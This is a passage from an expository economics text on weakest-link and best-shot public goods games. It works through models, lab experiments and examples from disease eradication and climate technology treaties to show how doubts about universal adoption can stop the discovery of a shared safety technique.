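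Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse a weakest-link game in which each person chooses how much to contribute and only they know their own cost. An additional unit from one person raises G, the level of the public good, only if everyone else gives at least as much. Each person therefore discounts the value of that unit by the probability that nobody else has a higher cost, so people give too little even in the best equilibrium.

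In one of their examples, the benefit from a level G of the public good is G − ½G², so someone with a cost of c per unit prefers a level of 1 − c. Two people have costs between 0 and 1, and the probability that a cost is below c is √c, which makes the average cost 1/3. When neither knows the other's cost, a person with a cost of 0.25 prefers a level of 0.75 but gives only 0.5. The expected supply is 1/3, compared with 1/2 if both knew each other's costs and chose the best equilibrium.

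A person contributes even less when they expect their partner's cost to be higher. If the partner's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which raises its average to 1/2, the person with a cost of 0.25 cuts their contribution from 0.5 to 0.29, even though their own costs and benefits have not changed.

Barbieri and Malueg find that whether the two can solve this by talking depends on how precisely they can state their costs. If both can state their exact costs, there is an equilibrium in which they tell the truth and then give the amount that the person with the higher cost prefers. That person has no reason to lie, because they get the amount they want. The other person would like more of the good, so exaggerating their cost could only hurt them.

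Vague messages about costs aren't credible. If people can say only whether their costs come from a favourable or an unfavourable range, everyone has a reason to say "favourable" to encourage the partner to give more, so the partner has no reason to believe it. By the same logic, a producer that only declares its commitment to safety gives the others less assurance than one that discloses what the technique would cost it.

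### When partial adoption is worth something

Producers can free-ride again if some protection remains when one of them refuses. Richard Cornes extended the theory to such goods, called weaker-link goods, in a 1993 article on dyke maintenance and income redistribution. Arce and Sandler later compared two weaker-link goods. As in their better-shot game, two players can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit.

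In the first game, a single unit from one player is worth 2 to each of them, one unit from both is worth 4, and two units from both are worth 8. The payoffs after costs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 gives 0 | Player 2 gives 1 | Player 2 gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives 0** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Player 1 gives 1** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **Player 1 gives 2** | −1, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |

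There are seven equilibria. The three in which the players match are the same as under the weakest-link rule. In two others, one player gives 1 and the other gives nothing, and in the last two, one gives 2 and the other gives 1. There are this many because many of the choices are exact ties. If each unit cost slightly more than 2, the only equilibrium would be for both to give nothing, and if it cost slightly less, both would give 2. A small reduction in adoption cost can therefore move both players from giving nothing to giving 2.

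In the second game, a single unit from one player is worth 3 instead of 2. The benefit is 3.5 if one player gives 2 and the other nothing, and 6.5 if one gives 2 and the other gives 1. The benefits are unchanged when both players give the same amount.

| | Player 2 gives 0 | Player 2 gives 1 | Player 2 gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Player 1 gives 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
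| **Player 1 gives 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Now, if neither player randomises, the only equilibria have one player giving 1 and the other giving nothing. A player whose partner gives 1 already has a benefit of 3, and matching the partner would cost 2 but raise the benefit by only 1. Both players would be better off if each gave 2, but each would then want to cut back to 1 while the other still gave 2.

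Suppose that when four of the five producers adopt, each producer gets a partial benefit of 7. The last producer then gains 3 by adopting at a cost of 2, so it adopts. If the partial benefit is 9, it gains only 1 and refuses, even if it is certain the other four will adopt. Adoption by all five remains an equilibrium only if the partial benefit is no more than B − c, which is 8. Partial protection makes a single refusal less harmful, but it can also lead a producer to refuse.

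### What groups do in the laboratory

In the main weakest-link experiments, every player can afford to contribute and gains if everyone does. The experiments therefore test how people act when they are unsure whether others will contribute, and provide little evidence about producers that lack the money to adopt or would lose by adopting.

The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7, without discussion. Raising one's own number by 1 cost 10 cents, and each player received 20 cents more for every 1 added to the group's lowest number. The best equilibrium was for everyone to choose 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached it. In the seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the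 lowest number was 1 in every round after the third.

Weber also gathers results from later experiments with similar games. The table shows the lowest number chosen in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The assurance calculation helps explain the pattern. Choosing 7 instead of 6 gains 10 cents if everyone else chooses 7, and loses 10 cents otherwise, so a player needs an assurance of at least 0.5 that everyone else will choose 7. In a pair, the other player must therefore choose 7 with probability at least 0.5, while in a group of fifteen, each of the fourteen others must do so with probability of about 0.95. Our adoption example requires a π of only 0.2, so these results may be too pessimistic for a technique that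 is cheap relative to its benefit.

Cornes and Hartley's reasoning also predicts failure in larger groups. If players credit themselves with only 1/n of the 20 cents, choosing a higher number isn't worth the 10 cents it costs once there are more than two players. On this account, players respond to a weak incentive to free-ride. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, instead attributes the outcomes to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing what the others will do.

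Weber's own experiment helps decide between the two explanations because it varies what players know but not the payoffs. Five groups of twelve played together from the start, and the lowest number fell to 1 in all of them. Twelve other groups began as pairs and grew to twelve, almost always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest number in every earlier round. In the other three, they had waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's history.

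Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached twelve members, three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Group size and payoffs alone cannot explain this difference, so Crawford's account fits better. But the evidence is limited, because the differences were only weakly significant (p-values of about 0.1 and 0.07) when Weber counted each group as a single observation.

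Slow growth mattered too. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide when to add people. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. A technique might therefore spread more safely if it starts with two producers that already use it than if everyone decides at once, as long as each newcomer can see that the earlier adopters still use it.

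Relationships within the group can also provide assurance. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, measured how close group members felt to one another and found that more cohesive groups were more likely to reach the better outcomes in weakest-link games. This was mainly because of what members believed about each other, not because they cared more about each other's earnings.

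Small experimental groups may still coordinate better than large ones would. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, used a game about bank runs, in which the best outcome also depends on trusting others. When the better strategy was risky enough, groups larger than ten settled only on the worse equilibrium, while groups of ten did not always do so. The small-group results are the relevant ones for five producers, but they may not hold if dozens must adopt.

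### When nobody knows how much is enough

Producers may agree to adopt a technique without knowing how thoroughly they must use it. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested this with groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15.

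Under the weakest-link rule, each of the ten players had to reach the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens. Contributing 15 tokens cost a player €2.75, net of the player's own share of the return. This was worth paying if the chance that the other nine would all do the same was at least 0.18, close to the 0.2 in our adoption example. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20, with every whole number equally likely. Carlsson and colleagues ran the same three versions under the sum rule, where the group's total contribution had to reach a threshold ten times as high.

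Before choosing, each player made a non-binding pledge that the whole group could see. The average chance of reaching the threshold was then:

| What players knew about the threshold | Weakest-link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 90% | 60% |
| A narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| A wide range | 15% | 50% |

Pledges made a large difference. In an earlier round without them, the weakest-link groups that knew the threshold succeeded only 30% of the time, and those facing the wide range only 2%. Practice could have contributed, because the round with pledges always came second, but players received no results between rounds and had little to learn from. Nothing forced anyone to keep a pledge, so the improvement is good evidence that reassurance works on doubtful players, at least when they know exactly what to promise.

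In theory, uncertainty about the threshold should not have stopped the weakest-link groups. Each token above the tenth cost a player 45 cents after the player's own return. If all ten players gave one more token within the wide range, they added a one-in-eleven chance of saving €15 each, worth about €1.36 per player. Everyone giving 20 was therefore the best equilibrium.

Average contributions were about the same whether or not players knew the threshold. A small minority of players caused the failures. With the wide range, 5% of players gave nothing. If such players are distributed randomly, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one. This matches the 40% of groups that had no chance of success because someone gave fewer than ten tokens. Other players could make up for them under the sum rule but not under the weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, even the narrow range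 cut the success rate by about half, though any player could have removed their own part of the risk by giving 16 tokens instead of 15, which would have cost another 45 cents.

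## The two stages as one game: how expected adoption decides whether anyone discovers

We solved the discovery stage by assuming that every producer would adopt the technique, but a producer deciding whether to pay for research can't assume this. If even one other producer will refuse the technique, discovering it brings no benefit, so the producer must predict how the adoption stage will turn out before it spends anything.

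### Goods that need both stages

Most of the examples come from public health. *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health* (Sandler and Arce, 2002) classifies health measures by aggregation rule as well as by rivalry and excludability. It concludes that some measures need international cooperation but many don't.

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett treats investigating an unusual outbreak as a best-shot good, since one expert team is enough. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives as long as one country still has it. Eradication by vaccination needs both stages, because somebody must discover a vaccine and then every country must use it.

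Malaria treatment poses a similar problem. Barrett explains that doctors can slow resistance to artemisinin by giving it only in combination with other drugs. If even one country uses it without them, resistant strains may develop there and spread around the world, and researchers must then look for a replacement. Barrett expects each country to be more willing to rely on the combination if it is sure all the others will too.

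Barrett (2003) models the adoption stage in *Global Disease Eradication*, which assumes that a fully effective vaccine already exists. Each country chooses what fraction of its people to vaccinate. The disease dies out in a country if this fraction reaches a critical level, 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical level is about 83%. Eradication requires every country to reach this level, so it depends on the country with the lowest vaccination rate. Under some conditions there are two equilibria, one in which every country merely controls the disease and one in which every country eliminates it and can then stop vaccinating. If all of them prefer eradication, they may need only to coordinate. But Barrett proves that coordination is not always enough, even among identical countries. The last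 country with the disease considers only its own gain from eliminating it, and the other countries' efforts have already made it safer. It may therefore refuse even when eradication would be best for the world.

*COVID-19 Activities* (Sandler 2023) comes closer to joining the two stages. After the best-shot discovery of a vaccine, poor countries still need help to obtain and distribute it, which Sandler calls a "dynamic collective action worry". Sandler says that earlier work, including a survey written with Wolfgang Buchholz, mentioned the aggregation rules but did not work out the games they imply for Covid. Sandler works them out, but analyses the weakest-link and best-shot activities separately. No published model appears to make the prize for winning a best-shot game depend on the result of a weakest-link game. The model below combines the two games using published parts.

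### Working backward

Let B be 10 and c be 2 for each of the five producers, as before, and let F be 6. In the adoption stage, the discoverer cannot recover the 6 it has spent, so it follows the same rule as the other four and adopts if its π is at least 0.2.

Now go back to the discovery stage. If adoption is certain, a lone discoverer gains 10 − 2 − 6 = 2, the other four gain 8 each, and the group gains 34. If adoption is uncertain, a producer that pays for the discovery and then adopts has an expected gain of πB − c − F. It will pay only if

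π ≥ (F + c)/B = (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8

The discoverer needs four times as much assurance as an ordinary adopter, because the discoverer risks 8 to gain 10, while the adopter risks only 2.

It therefore takes less doubt to stop discovery than to stop adoption. The producer that trusts each of the other four with probability 0.9 has a π of 0.66, which is enough for it to adopt an existing technique. But it won't try to discover one, because it would expect to lose 1.4. If the discoverer adopted for certain and the others each did so with probability 0.9, the group's expected gain would be 17.6, net of the research cost. Discovery requires a π of at least 0.8, so each of the other four must be reliable with probability of at least 0.946.

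Even when π is above 0.8, doubt about adoption makes discovery less likely. Suppose all five producers decide at once and each pays F with the same probability, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A producer is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance that none of the other four pays equals F divided by the technique's value to it. With certain adoption, the technique is worth 8, and the chance that none of the five pays is (6/8)^(5/4), or about 70%. If π is 0.9, the technique is worth only 7, and this chance rises to 82%.

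Producers may be unable to put a number on π. Kelsey and Le Roux (2017), in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, studied best-shot and weakest-link games under ambiguity (uncertainty without known probabilities). Their players often chose a safe strategy. Suppose a producer knows only that π is between 0.6 and 0.95, and judges each choice by its worst case. It will adopt an existing technique but won't pay to discover one.

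Expectations about adoption can also determine who pays for the research. Suppose everyone believes that all five producers will adopt a technique discovered by producer 1, but that nobody will adopt one discovered by anyone else. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, because universal adoption and universal refusal are both equilibria. Only producer 1 then has a reason to pay, which settles who volunteers. But if producer 1 can't afford the research, nobody does it, because the others expect their discoveries to be refused.

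### One expected refusal

Now suppose one producer's adoption cost is 12 and the others' costs remain at 2. As in the adoption stage, that producer's refusal reduces π to zero for the other four, so none of them pays for the discovery either. If all five adopted, their benefits would total 50, their adoption costs 20 and the research cost 6. The group therefore misses a gain of 24 because adopting would leave one producer 2 worse off.

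In this example, the discovery stage stalls because of the adoption stage. Any of the four willing producers would pay F if it knew that all the others would adopt the technique and that nobody else would pay. An observer might mistakenly blame the cost of the research or free-riding among potential discoverers, because the observer would see only that nobody is doing the research. No producer ever refuses the technique, since it doesn't exist yet.

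The funding of polio eradication ran into a similar problem. In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in Nigeria, declined to take part in national immunisation days after Muslim leaders there claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the European Union then declined to pay for the programme in Nigeria as a whole because it believed the money would be wasted. The EU was deciding whether to fund the delivery of an existing vaccine rather than the discovery of a new one, but like our four willing producers, it had to pay first, and one refusal could make the payment useless.

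Suppose a foundation now offers to pay the whole of F. If one producer has an adoption cost of 12, the foundation spends 6 on a technique that nobody uses. If all five have a cost of 2 and each expects any other to adopt with probability 0.9, somebody makes the discovery and finds it worth adopting, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the other four will adopt it too. If π is below 0.2, the money is wasted again. Research money alone can therefore make up for moderate doubt, but not for severe doubt or an unwilling producer, unless the research also lowers the cost of adoption.

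Before funding the research, the foundation could ask each producer whether it would use the technique if it were already available and everyone else had adopted it. This would separate doubtful producers, which would say yes, from unwilling ones. But producers may not answer honestly, since one that hopes to be paid for adopting has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

All this assumes that producers look ahead. Many players in the best-shot experiments did so only after several rounds of practice, and a producer facing a new kind of technique has no earlier rounds to learn from. It may overlook the likely refusal to adopt, pay for the research anyway, and notice the problem only after spending the money.

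### What changes the outcome

A higher F raises the π needed for discovery but doesn't affect adoption. The required π is 0.3 if F is 1 and 0.8 if F is 6. If F is above 8, no producer will pay for the research even if adoption is certain. If the research succeeds only with probability s, a producer pays only if s × (10π − 2) is at least F. At F = 6 and s = 0.9, π must be at least 0.87. If s is below 0.75 at the same F, no producer will pay even if adoption is certain.

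Techniques that are cheap to discover should therefore go unused more often than expensive ones. A producer may pay for a cheap discovery even if it doubts that the others will adopt it, but it will pay for an expensive one only if it is confident that they will. Nobody will have paid to discover expensive techniques that seemed likely to be refused, so anyone who studied only the expensive techniques that already exist would overestimate how easy it is to get every producer to adopt one.

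The number of producers, n, has opposite effects on the two stages. If adoption is certain, each additional producer adds 8 to the group's gain, while the discoverer's own gain stays at 2. If adoption is uncertain and the producers decide independently, each additional producer also lowers π. A producer that trusts each of the others with probability 0.95 would adopt an existing technique in groups of up to 32, but would choose to discover one only in groups of up to five.

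A larger group is also more likely to include both a producer that can make the discovery at low cost and one that will refuse to adopt it. Suppose each producer has a 40% chance of a discovery cost of 6, and otherwise has a discovery cost of 12. Each also has a 5% chance of an adoption cost of 12 instead of 2. These chances are independent, everyone learns all the costs before deciding, and the group reaches the best available equilibrium.

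| Number of producers | Chance that somebody can make the discovery for 6 | Chance that all are willing to adopt | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 58% |
| 5 | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 36% | 36% |

With these numbers, a group of five is the most likely to succeed. Each producer beyond the fifth adds little to the chance of discovery but still adds a risk of refusal.

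When producers know one another's costs and expect the best equilibrium, discovery requires the lowest F + c in the group to be at most B, and full adoption requires the highest c to be at most B. Spreading the same total cost more unevenly can therefore help or hurt. In each row below, F is 6 for everyone, adoption costs add up to 25, and the group would gain 19 if it discovered and adopted the technique.

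| Adoption costs | Gain to the lowest-cost producer from discovering, if all adopt | Gain to the highest-cost producer from adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | −1 | 5 | No discovery |
| 2, 5, 5, 5, 8 | 2 | 2 | Discovery and full adoption |
| 1, 4, 4, 4, 12 | 3 | −2 | No discovery |

When all the costs are 5, every producer would adopt, but none has a low enough cost to make discovery worthwhile. A moderate spread gives one producer a low enough cost. In the last row that producer would gain even more, but the highest cost is above 10, so full adoption is impossible. The average cost is 5 in all three rows, so it can't be used to predict which group will succeed.

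### If producers commit first

Suppose the producers can make a binding promise, before research begins, to use whatever technique results. If all five sign, π is 1 and a lone discoverer gains 2. A less reliable promise can also work. If it raises the probability that each of the others will adopt from 0.9 to 0.95, π rises from 0.66 to 0.81, which is just enough for a lone discoverer to gain.

A producer that fears promising first, in case the others don't follow, can protect itself by promising to adopt only if the other four do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses games in which each player chooses a rule for responding to the others instead of a fixed contribution. (A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically.) For a class of "high-risk" weakest-link games, the paper proves that matching the lowest contribution among the others always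 does at least as well as any other rule, provided that nobody responds to higher contributions with a lower one.

Conditional promises remove the risk of adopting alone, which was the doubtful producer's reason to refuse. But if all five producers promise only to match one another, they could keep their promises by all refusing. So the contract must also require them to adopt if all five have promised to match. A producer that already knows its cost will be 12 still has no reason to sign.

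The high-cost producer might sign if it didn't yet know its cost. Suppose everyone knows that the technique will cost one producer 12 and the others 2, but not which one will pay 12. Each then has an expected cost of 4 and an expected net gain of 6 from full adoption. If they also share F equally, each expects to gain 4.8, so all five would sign. Once the discovery has revealed the costs, the high-cost producer would be better off breaking its promise, so the agreement has to be enforceable. If the producers wait for the discovery before negotiating, they lose the chance to agree while the costs are still uncertain, and the discovery may never happen.

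When producers make an early promise, nobody knows exactly what it will require. Carlsson and colleagues' weakest-link groups mostly failed when they were unsure of the threshold, even after making pledges, so a promise to use "whatever works" may provide little assurance. Producers could instead agree in advance on a test that the technique must pass and on the most that anyone will have to spend on it.

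Barrett also argues, in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, that countries should agree on how to finance an eradication campaign "even before the first dollar is spent", and should plan for the period after the last case. Otherwise a country can exploit the others' sunk spending by demanding money to finish its part. Barrett warns, in discussing promises to buy future vaccines, that governments find it hard to commit themselves. A promise alone may therefore not bring π close to 1.

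### If discovery is public news

So far we have assumed that every producer has heard about the discovery and knows that the others have too. Awaya and Krishna (2024), in *Spreading Information via Social Networks*, show what can happen when this assumption fails. In their example, three people can each adopt a new technology at a cost of c, and each receives 1 if the technology is useful and all three adopt. Someone who knows it is useful sends them a message, but each message has a small probability ε of getting lost.

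Suppose the message goes to the first person, who passes it to the second, who passes it to the third. If the third person receives it, they know that the other two did as well. The first person knows only that the other two will both receive it with probability (1 − ε)². If c is higher than this, the first person won't adopt, so nobody else will either. With ε at 0.1, nobody adopts when c is above 0.81, even though all three receive the message 73% of the time.

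Sending the message separately to all three doesn't raise the limit on c, which is still (1 − ε)². The second and third people are now more likely to hear the news, but everyone who hears it has the same doubt about the other two. Awaya and Krishna prove that the result is the same for every network without loops in which the news starts from a single person, however quickly it spreads.

In our five-producer game, suppose the discoverer sends a separate message to each of the other four, and all five are willing to adopt if they expect the others to. If each message has a chance ε of being lost, the discoverer's π is (1 − ε)⁴. A producer that has already made the discovery will adopt as long as it expects to lose no more than 33% of messages, but it will pay for the research only if it expects to lose no more than 5.4%. A public announcement that all five watch together avoids this problem,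 because everyone knows that everyone else has heard.

A field experiment in India, which Awaya and Krishna cite, suggests that the difference matters in practice. George, Gupta and Neggers sent voters text messages about candidates' criminal records. Messages with only that information had a negligible effect on vote shares. When the researchers added that other people were receiving the same text, vote shares moved by roughly 3%.

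Public news about who paid for the research can also give the other producers assurance. A producer that spends 6 can recover the money only if everyone adopts, so the others can infer that it intends to adopt the technique. If each of them previously expected every other producer to adopt with probability 0.9, each now has three uncertain partners instead of four, and its π rises from 0.66 to 0.73. The discoverer still depends on four others, so this doesn't help it directly, but it may make those four more willing to adopt.

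The discoverer benefits directly if it can see whether the others adopt before deciding whether to adopt itself. It then pays c only if all four have adopted, and its expected gain from making the discovery is π × (B − c) − F. The assurance it needs falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The improvement is small because waiting can save only the adoption cost of 2, and the discoverer has already spent 6 on the discovery.

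### If the discoverer can withhold the technique or charge for it

Under the strict weakest-link rule, the discoverer has good reason to publish, because it gains 8 from full adoption and nothing from keeping the technique to itself. But exclusive use may have other value, such as an advantage over competitors. If this were worth 9 after the adoption cost, the discoverer would keep the technique secret and gain 3 after paying F. The other four would each miss out on a gain of 8. Producers would then compete to make the discovery, but the public good would never be provided.

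*Incentivizing wealthy nations to participate in COVAX*, a 2020 working paper, describes a version of this problem in which rich countries could hoard the world's vaccine supply through direct deals with manufacturers, even though ending the pandemic required delivery everywhere. Vaccine doses are rivalrous, so a country that buys them for its own people leaves fewer for others. Knowledge of a technique doesn't run out, which removes one reason to hoard it but not the wish to stay ahead of competitors.

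The other producers could pay the discoverer to share. A fee of slightly more than 0.25 from each of the four would make publication worth more than 9 to it. Fees can also fund research that no producer would pay for alone. If F were 10, a lone discoverer would lose 2, but a fee of just over 0.5 from each of the others would make the research worthwhile. Each of the five producers gains 8 from full adoption, so fees could in principle let them fund research with an F of up to 40, the group's entire gain.

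Fees can also reduce the assurance needed for discovery. Let F be 6 again, and suppose each of the other four producers owes the discoverer 1 if all five adopt. Full adoption is then worth 14 to the discoverer before costs, so the π it needs to make the discovery falls from 0.8 to 8/14, or 0.57. The π the others need to adopt rises only from 0.2 to 2/9, or 0.22. A producer that expects each of the others to adopt with probability 0.9, which makes π about 0.66, will now pay for the discovery. If the fee were due whether or not everyone adopted, the others would need a π of 0.3.

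These calculations assume that the producers agree on the fee beforehand. Once the technique exists, the others have no reason to consider what it cost to discover. In another chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the economist Michael Kremer argues that after a company had developed a malaria vaccine, countries would try to buy it at close to manufacturing cost. A technique that is cheap to copy might then sell for almost nothing. Barrett's chapter defends patents, arguing that firms would otherwise have little incentive to do research. But a patent gives the discoverer less bargaining power under the weakest-link rule, because it would lose its own gain of 8 if it excluded even one producer.

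An adopter can even demand money from the discoverer. Suppose four producers have agreed to adopt, and the fifth will do so only if the discoverer pays it 3. The discoverer agrees, because paying 3 is better than losing the whole 8. But that leaves it with 5, less than the 6 it spent on the research, so it would have done better not to start. A producer that foresees a demand of more than 2 will therefore not do the research, even if every producer's adoption cost is low.

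The highest adoption cost also limits what the discoverer can charge. If one producer has a cost of 9, it will refuse any uniform fee above 1, and nobody will receive the benefit. The discoverer could charge that producer less than the others, but then each of the others would have a reason to claim a high cost. The producer whose cost is 12 would accept a fee of at most −2, so somebody would have to pay it to adopt.

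## When research makes adoption cheaper: models of technology treaties

So far the adoption cost c has been fixed, regardless of research spending. But research can also make a technique cheaper to use, and if it becomes cheap enough, producers will adopt it without a treaty. Climate economists have studied this in models where countries first pay for research and then decide whether to adopt the result. These are the published models most similar to the two-stage game.

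The economists turned to technology because treaties that limit emissions directly had achieved little. Barrett (2022) cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 cut domestic emissions by 7% in the countries with targets, but at best had no effect on the world total. Theory also predicts that such treaties achieve little. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett 2010) uses a standard model in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. In this model, a self-enforcing agreement, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, has only three members. In an example with 100 countries, such a treaty raises the total cut from 100 units to 106, whereas the best total would be 10,000.

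### A fixed cost of adoption

*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) examines whether countries would do better with a treaty on a new technology that eliminates emissions. In the model in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2014), each country first decides how much to pay towards research, whose results are open to all, and then whether to join a treaty on adoption. The members next decide together whether to adopt, and finally each outsider decides for itself.

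Suppose that each country's adoption is worth 1 to every country, itself included, and costs the adopter c, which is more than 1. No country will adopt alone. If a group of k members all adopt, each gains k − c, so the group adopts only if k is at least c. The treaty attracts the smallest number of members that meets this condition. They all stay, because if one left, the rest would stop adopting. Any additional member could leave and still benefit from the others' adoption, which would continue.

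Barrett's 2010 paper gives a numerical example of such a game, in which 100 countries can remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each country can remove up to 10 units, and each unit removed is worth 1 to every country.

| Cost of removing a unit | Countries that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.5 | 80 | 5 | 800 | 16,400 | 20,500 |
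| 19.5 | 20 | 5 | 200 | 16,100 | 80,500 |

The treaty is large only when there is little to gain from it. Cutting the cost by three quarters cuts membership by three quarters and hardly changes the total gain. But if the cost fell just below 1, the amount a country gains from each unit it removes, all 100 countries would act without a treaty and the total gain would be about 99,000.

Countries may be willing to fund the research even if they expect such a weak treaty. In Barrett's 2006 model, they pay before they know whether they will be members or outsiders, so each considers the average gain, which is 164 in the first row of the table. If the research needs an equal payment of less than 164 from all 100 countries, no country gains by paying less than its share, because any shortfall would mean no technology. The research can therefore go ahead even though most of the benefit goes to countries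 that refuse to adopt.

Barrett concluded that a technology treaty generally does no better than an emissions treaty. The exception is a technology with increasing returns to adoption, which becomes cheaper for each country as more countries use it.

### Research until adoption pays for itself

In *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (2009; journal version 2010), Hoel and de Zeeuw reached a more hopeful conclusion by letting research lower the cost of adoption. In their model, M is the countries' total research spending, and the adoption cost c(M) falls as M rises. One country's adoption is again worth 1 to every country, so each country adopts on its own once c(M) falls to 1. The research spending needed to reach this point is M̄, so c(M̄) = 1.

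In their example there are 20 countries and c(M) = 225/M, which makes M̄ equal to 225. The best plan for the whole group minimises the total cost of research and adoption:

20 × 225/M + M

This is lowest when M is the square root of 4,500, or about 67. Each country then pays 3.35 for research and 3.35 to adopt. It receives 20, because all 20 countries adopt, for a net benefit of 13.29. But a country that pays 3.35 to adopt gains only 1 from its own adoption, so this plan works only if something binds the countries to it.

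Without an agreement, nobody does any research in one equilibrium. In another, each country contributes 11.25, the total reaches 225, and everyone adopts. Each country's net benefit is then 20 − 1 − 11.25 = 7.75. No country wants to contribute less, because any shortfall would leave the adoption cost above 1 and nobody would adopt, or more, because the extra spending would exceed the saving in its own adoption cost.

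This second equilibrium exists whenever a country's share of the research, M̄/n, is at most n − 1, which is the country's gain from full adoption minus the adoption cost of 1. With 20 countries, M̄ can be as high as 380.

The countries now spend more than three times the ideal amount on research. Raising it from 67 to 225 costs each country an extra 7.90 and reduces its adoption cost by only 2.35, but no country has to promise to adopt. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements, explains a similar effect. If countries are tempted to break their emission limits, the best self-enforcing agreement can require more investment in green technology than would otherwise be ideal, because a country that already has plenty of renewable energy gains less by exceeding its limit.

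Trust still matters, but now at the research stage. If a country can't recover its 11.25 when others fail to contribute, it should contribute only if the probability that all 19 others will contribute is at least 11.25/19, or 0.59. If the others decide independently, each must contribute with a probability of about 0.97.

### Why more countries stay in the treaty

Hoel and de Zeeuw then add a treaty. Countries first decide whether to join, and those that have joined decide whether to act as a coalition or disband. A coalition that goes ahead pays for all the research itself, and its members also commit themselves to adopt. With k members, the research level that suits them best is 15√k, and each member's net benefit is

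k − 30/√k

This is −1 for nine members and 0.51 for ten. If the countries had no fallback, the stable coalition would have ten members, for the same reason as in Barrett's model: if one left, the remaining nine would give up, so nobody would leave. The ten outsiders would get 10 each, and the average over all 20 countries would be 5.26, less than the 7.75 they could have had with no treaty.

But if the coalition disbands, the countries can all share the research equally and get 7.75 each. Fifteen members would therefore disband, because they would get only 7.25 each by going ahead, while 16 would go ahead and get 8.5 each. If a country left a coalition of 16, the other 15 would disband and it would get 7.75 instead of 8.5, so no member leaves. In a coalition of 17, each member would get 9.72, but one that left would get 16 from the adoption of the remaining 16. The largest stable coalition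 therefore has 16 members.

| Arrangement | Total research | Adoption cost | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 67 | 3.35 | 13.29 | – | 13.29 |
| No cooperation, all share the research | 225 | 1 | 7.75 (all countries) | – | 7.75 |
| Coalition of 10 | 47 | 4.74 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Coalition of 16 | 60 | 3.75 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |

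The members of the larger coalition do only slightly better than they would without a treaty. Most of the improvement goes to the four outsiders, who pay for neither research nor adoption.

The treaty is this large because countries hope for a good outcome even if the coalition disbands. If they instead expected no research at all, 15 members would rather go ahead and get 7.25 each than disband and get nothing. A country could then leave the coalition of 16 without ending it, and the same would be true of each smaller coalition down to ten.

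Hoel and de Zeeuw point out that membership must also remain binding after the research is done. In the coalition of 16, adoption costs each member 3.75, and its own adoption brings it a benefit of only 1. Each member would therefore gain 2.75 by backing out then if the others still adopted.

The size of the coalition also depends on how hard it is to lower the adoption cost. The next table keeps the 20 countries but replaces the 225 in the formula with other numbers.

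| Research needed for unprompted adoption | Net benefit without a treaty | Largest stable coalition | Average net benefit with it | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.00 | 19 | 14.64 | 15.53 |
| 225 | 7.75 | 16 | 10.00 | 13.29 |
| 360 | 1.00 | 12 | 5.43 | 11.51 |

When research can easily lower the cost of adoption, countries do well even without a treaty, and nearly all of them join one. When lowering the cost is hard, countries do poorly without a treaty, so smaller coalitions are willing to go ahead and more countries can free-ride on them.

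### Would one discoverer be enough?

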